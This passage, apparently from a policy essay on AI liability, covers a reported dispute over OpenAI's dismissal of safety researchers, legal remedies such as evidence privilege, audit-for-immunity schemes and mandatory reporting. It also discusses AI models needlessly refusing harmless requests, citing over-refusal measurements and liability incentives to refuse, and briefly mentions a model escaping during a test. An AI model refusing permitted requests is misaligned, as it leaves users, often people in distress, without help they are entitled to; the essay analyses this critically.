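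In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

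The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

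Nobody has shown that liability caused the dismissals, and neither side cited it. OpenAI was under investigation at the time, which gave it a legal reason to control what employees told outsiders. It would also want to protect trade secrets and security information. Internal messages about the investigation might show which concern led to the dismissals. Even if OpenAI acted only to protect confidential information, its staff may now be more careful about what they tell outside evaluators.

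### Remedies and what they give up

A legislature could bar plaintiffs from using safety research that a developer has disclosed. Similar rules exist in other fields. Plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an air crash, and a 2005 federal law keeps hospitals' reports to patient safety organizations out of most lawsuits.

In the earlier table's example, such a rule would remove the penalty for running the study but wouldn't make the fix worthwhile. If the chance of having to pay stayed at 5 percent, a $100 million fix would save only $40 million in expected damages. Any further pressure to make the fix would have to come from customers or regulators who read the results. The rule could also deprive victims of their best evidence, and a company might disclose damaging documents just to keep them from a jury. To limit these problems, a law could protect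 the published results but not emails in which managers decided to ignore them.

Developers could also receive immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this a "carrot", in contrast with the "stick" of lawsuits. Haykel's "net" is a scheme that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault, so evidence that a company knew of a danger would no longer affect whether victims were paid. But the scheme would give developers little financial reason to take care unless their contributions rose with the harm they caused, as large employers' premiums do under workers' compensation.

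*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the exchange. A government commission would license private organizations to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers that chose to join and met the standards would be immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of their models, but not from suits over accidents such as a model escaping during a test. A developer would lose this immunity if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its auditor withdrew certification.

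Ball anticipates that developers might choose the most lenient auditor. If the commission found an auditor negligent, it could revoke the auditor's license, and every developer certified by that auditor would lose its protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid lax auditors.

Ball defends the exchange by comparing AI to telephones and electricity, whose providers generally aren't liable for crimes their customers commit. Because intelligence has so many uses, Ball doubts courts could sensibly decide which misuses a developer should have foreseen. The comparison is weaker when a model gives expert help to a criminal, because a developer can train a model to refuse, while an electricity company can't easily tell what its customers are doing.

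The plan would encourage candor because a developer could show worrying test results to an auditor without giving them to people suing over misuse. It also demands more than SB 3444 did, since an outside body would check the developer's work every year. But a hospital shut down by a criminal's AI-written worm would have no claim against a certified developer that had been careless but not reckless. Recklessness usually involves ignoring a known danger, so a developer might keep its protection by not looking for dangers its auditor hadn't told it to test for.

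Mandatory reporting limits companies' ability to stay silent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to their managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities, but it doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR as protected recipients. Companies may respond to reporting rules by defining incidents narrowly, and they can't report dangers they have never looked for. Their reports may also give plaintiffs more evidence.

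Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for and disclose the harm they do, or that don't hire independent investigators. In the earlier table, damages for the developer that skipped the study would have to be more than 3.2 times as high before the study and fix cost less than skipping them. He also suggests making executives personally liable for some catastrophes if their company had not hired such investigators. The allegation about Mosseri's presentation shows why it matters what executives are liable for. Liability for what they know gives lawyers a reason to keep them uninformed, whereas liability for failing to hire investigators gives executives a reason to learn more.

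Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully solve the problem, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and must empower independent experts to check. This would give up some of liability's flexibility, because regulators would have to decide in advance what developers should look for. It would also need experts who know enough about frontier models but don't depend on the developers for access or money.

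### Refusing useful requests

Developers can also avoid lawsuits by making their models less useful, much as doctors practice defensive medicine. A user who acts on a chatbot's bad medical advice may sue, but a user whose chatbot refused to explain a symptom almost never can. The developer is therefore liable for some of the harm from bad answers but little of the harm from needless refusals.

Suppose a chatbot answers a certain kind of medical question 10 million times a year. Each answer is worth $1 to the user on average and earns the developer one cent. The answers also lead to one injury a year costing $1 million, and the developer has a 30 percent chance of having to pay for it. Society gains a net $9 million a year from the answers, but the developer earns $100,000 and expects to pay $300,000, so it would do better to refuse to answer.

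AI models sometimes refuse harmless requests. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues tested models with safe questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program, and Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright. They attributed the refusals to models' oversensitivity to certain words, and nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits caused that oversensitivity. More precise safeguards can avoid most of the problem. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a filter against requests for help with weapons increased its model's refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

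Competition also limits refusals, because users can switch to a more helpful chatbot. Altman's decision to relax ChatGPT's restrictions for adults, seven weeks after the Raines sued, suggests that OpenAI felt this pressure. The incentive to refuse is probably strongest for questions that bring in little revenue and come from people in distress, who may have no better source of help.

A cap on payments for catastrophes would barely affect these refusals, since the lawsuits that prompt them usually concern one injured person. A low limit on what each user could recover would make developers more willing to answer but also weaken their incentive to make the answers safe.
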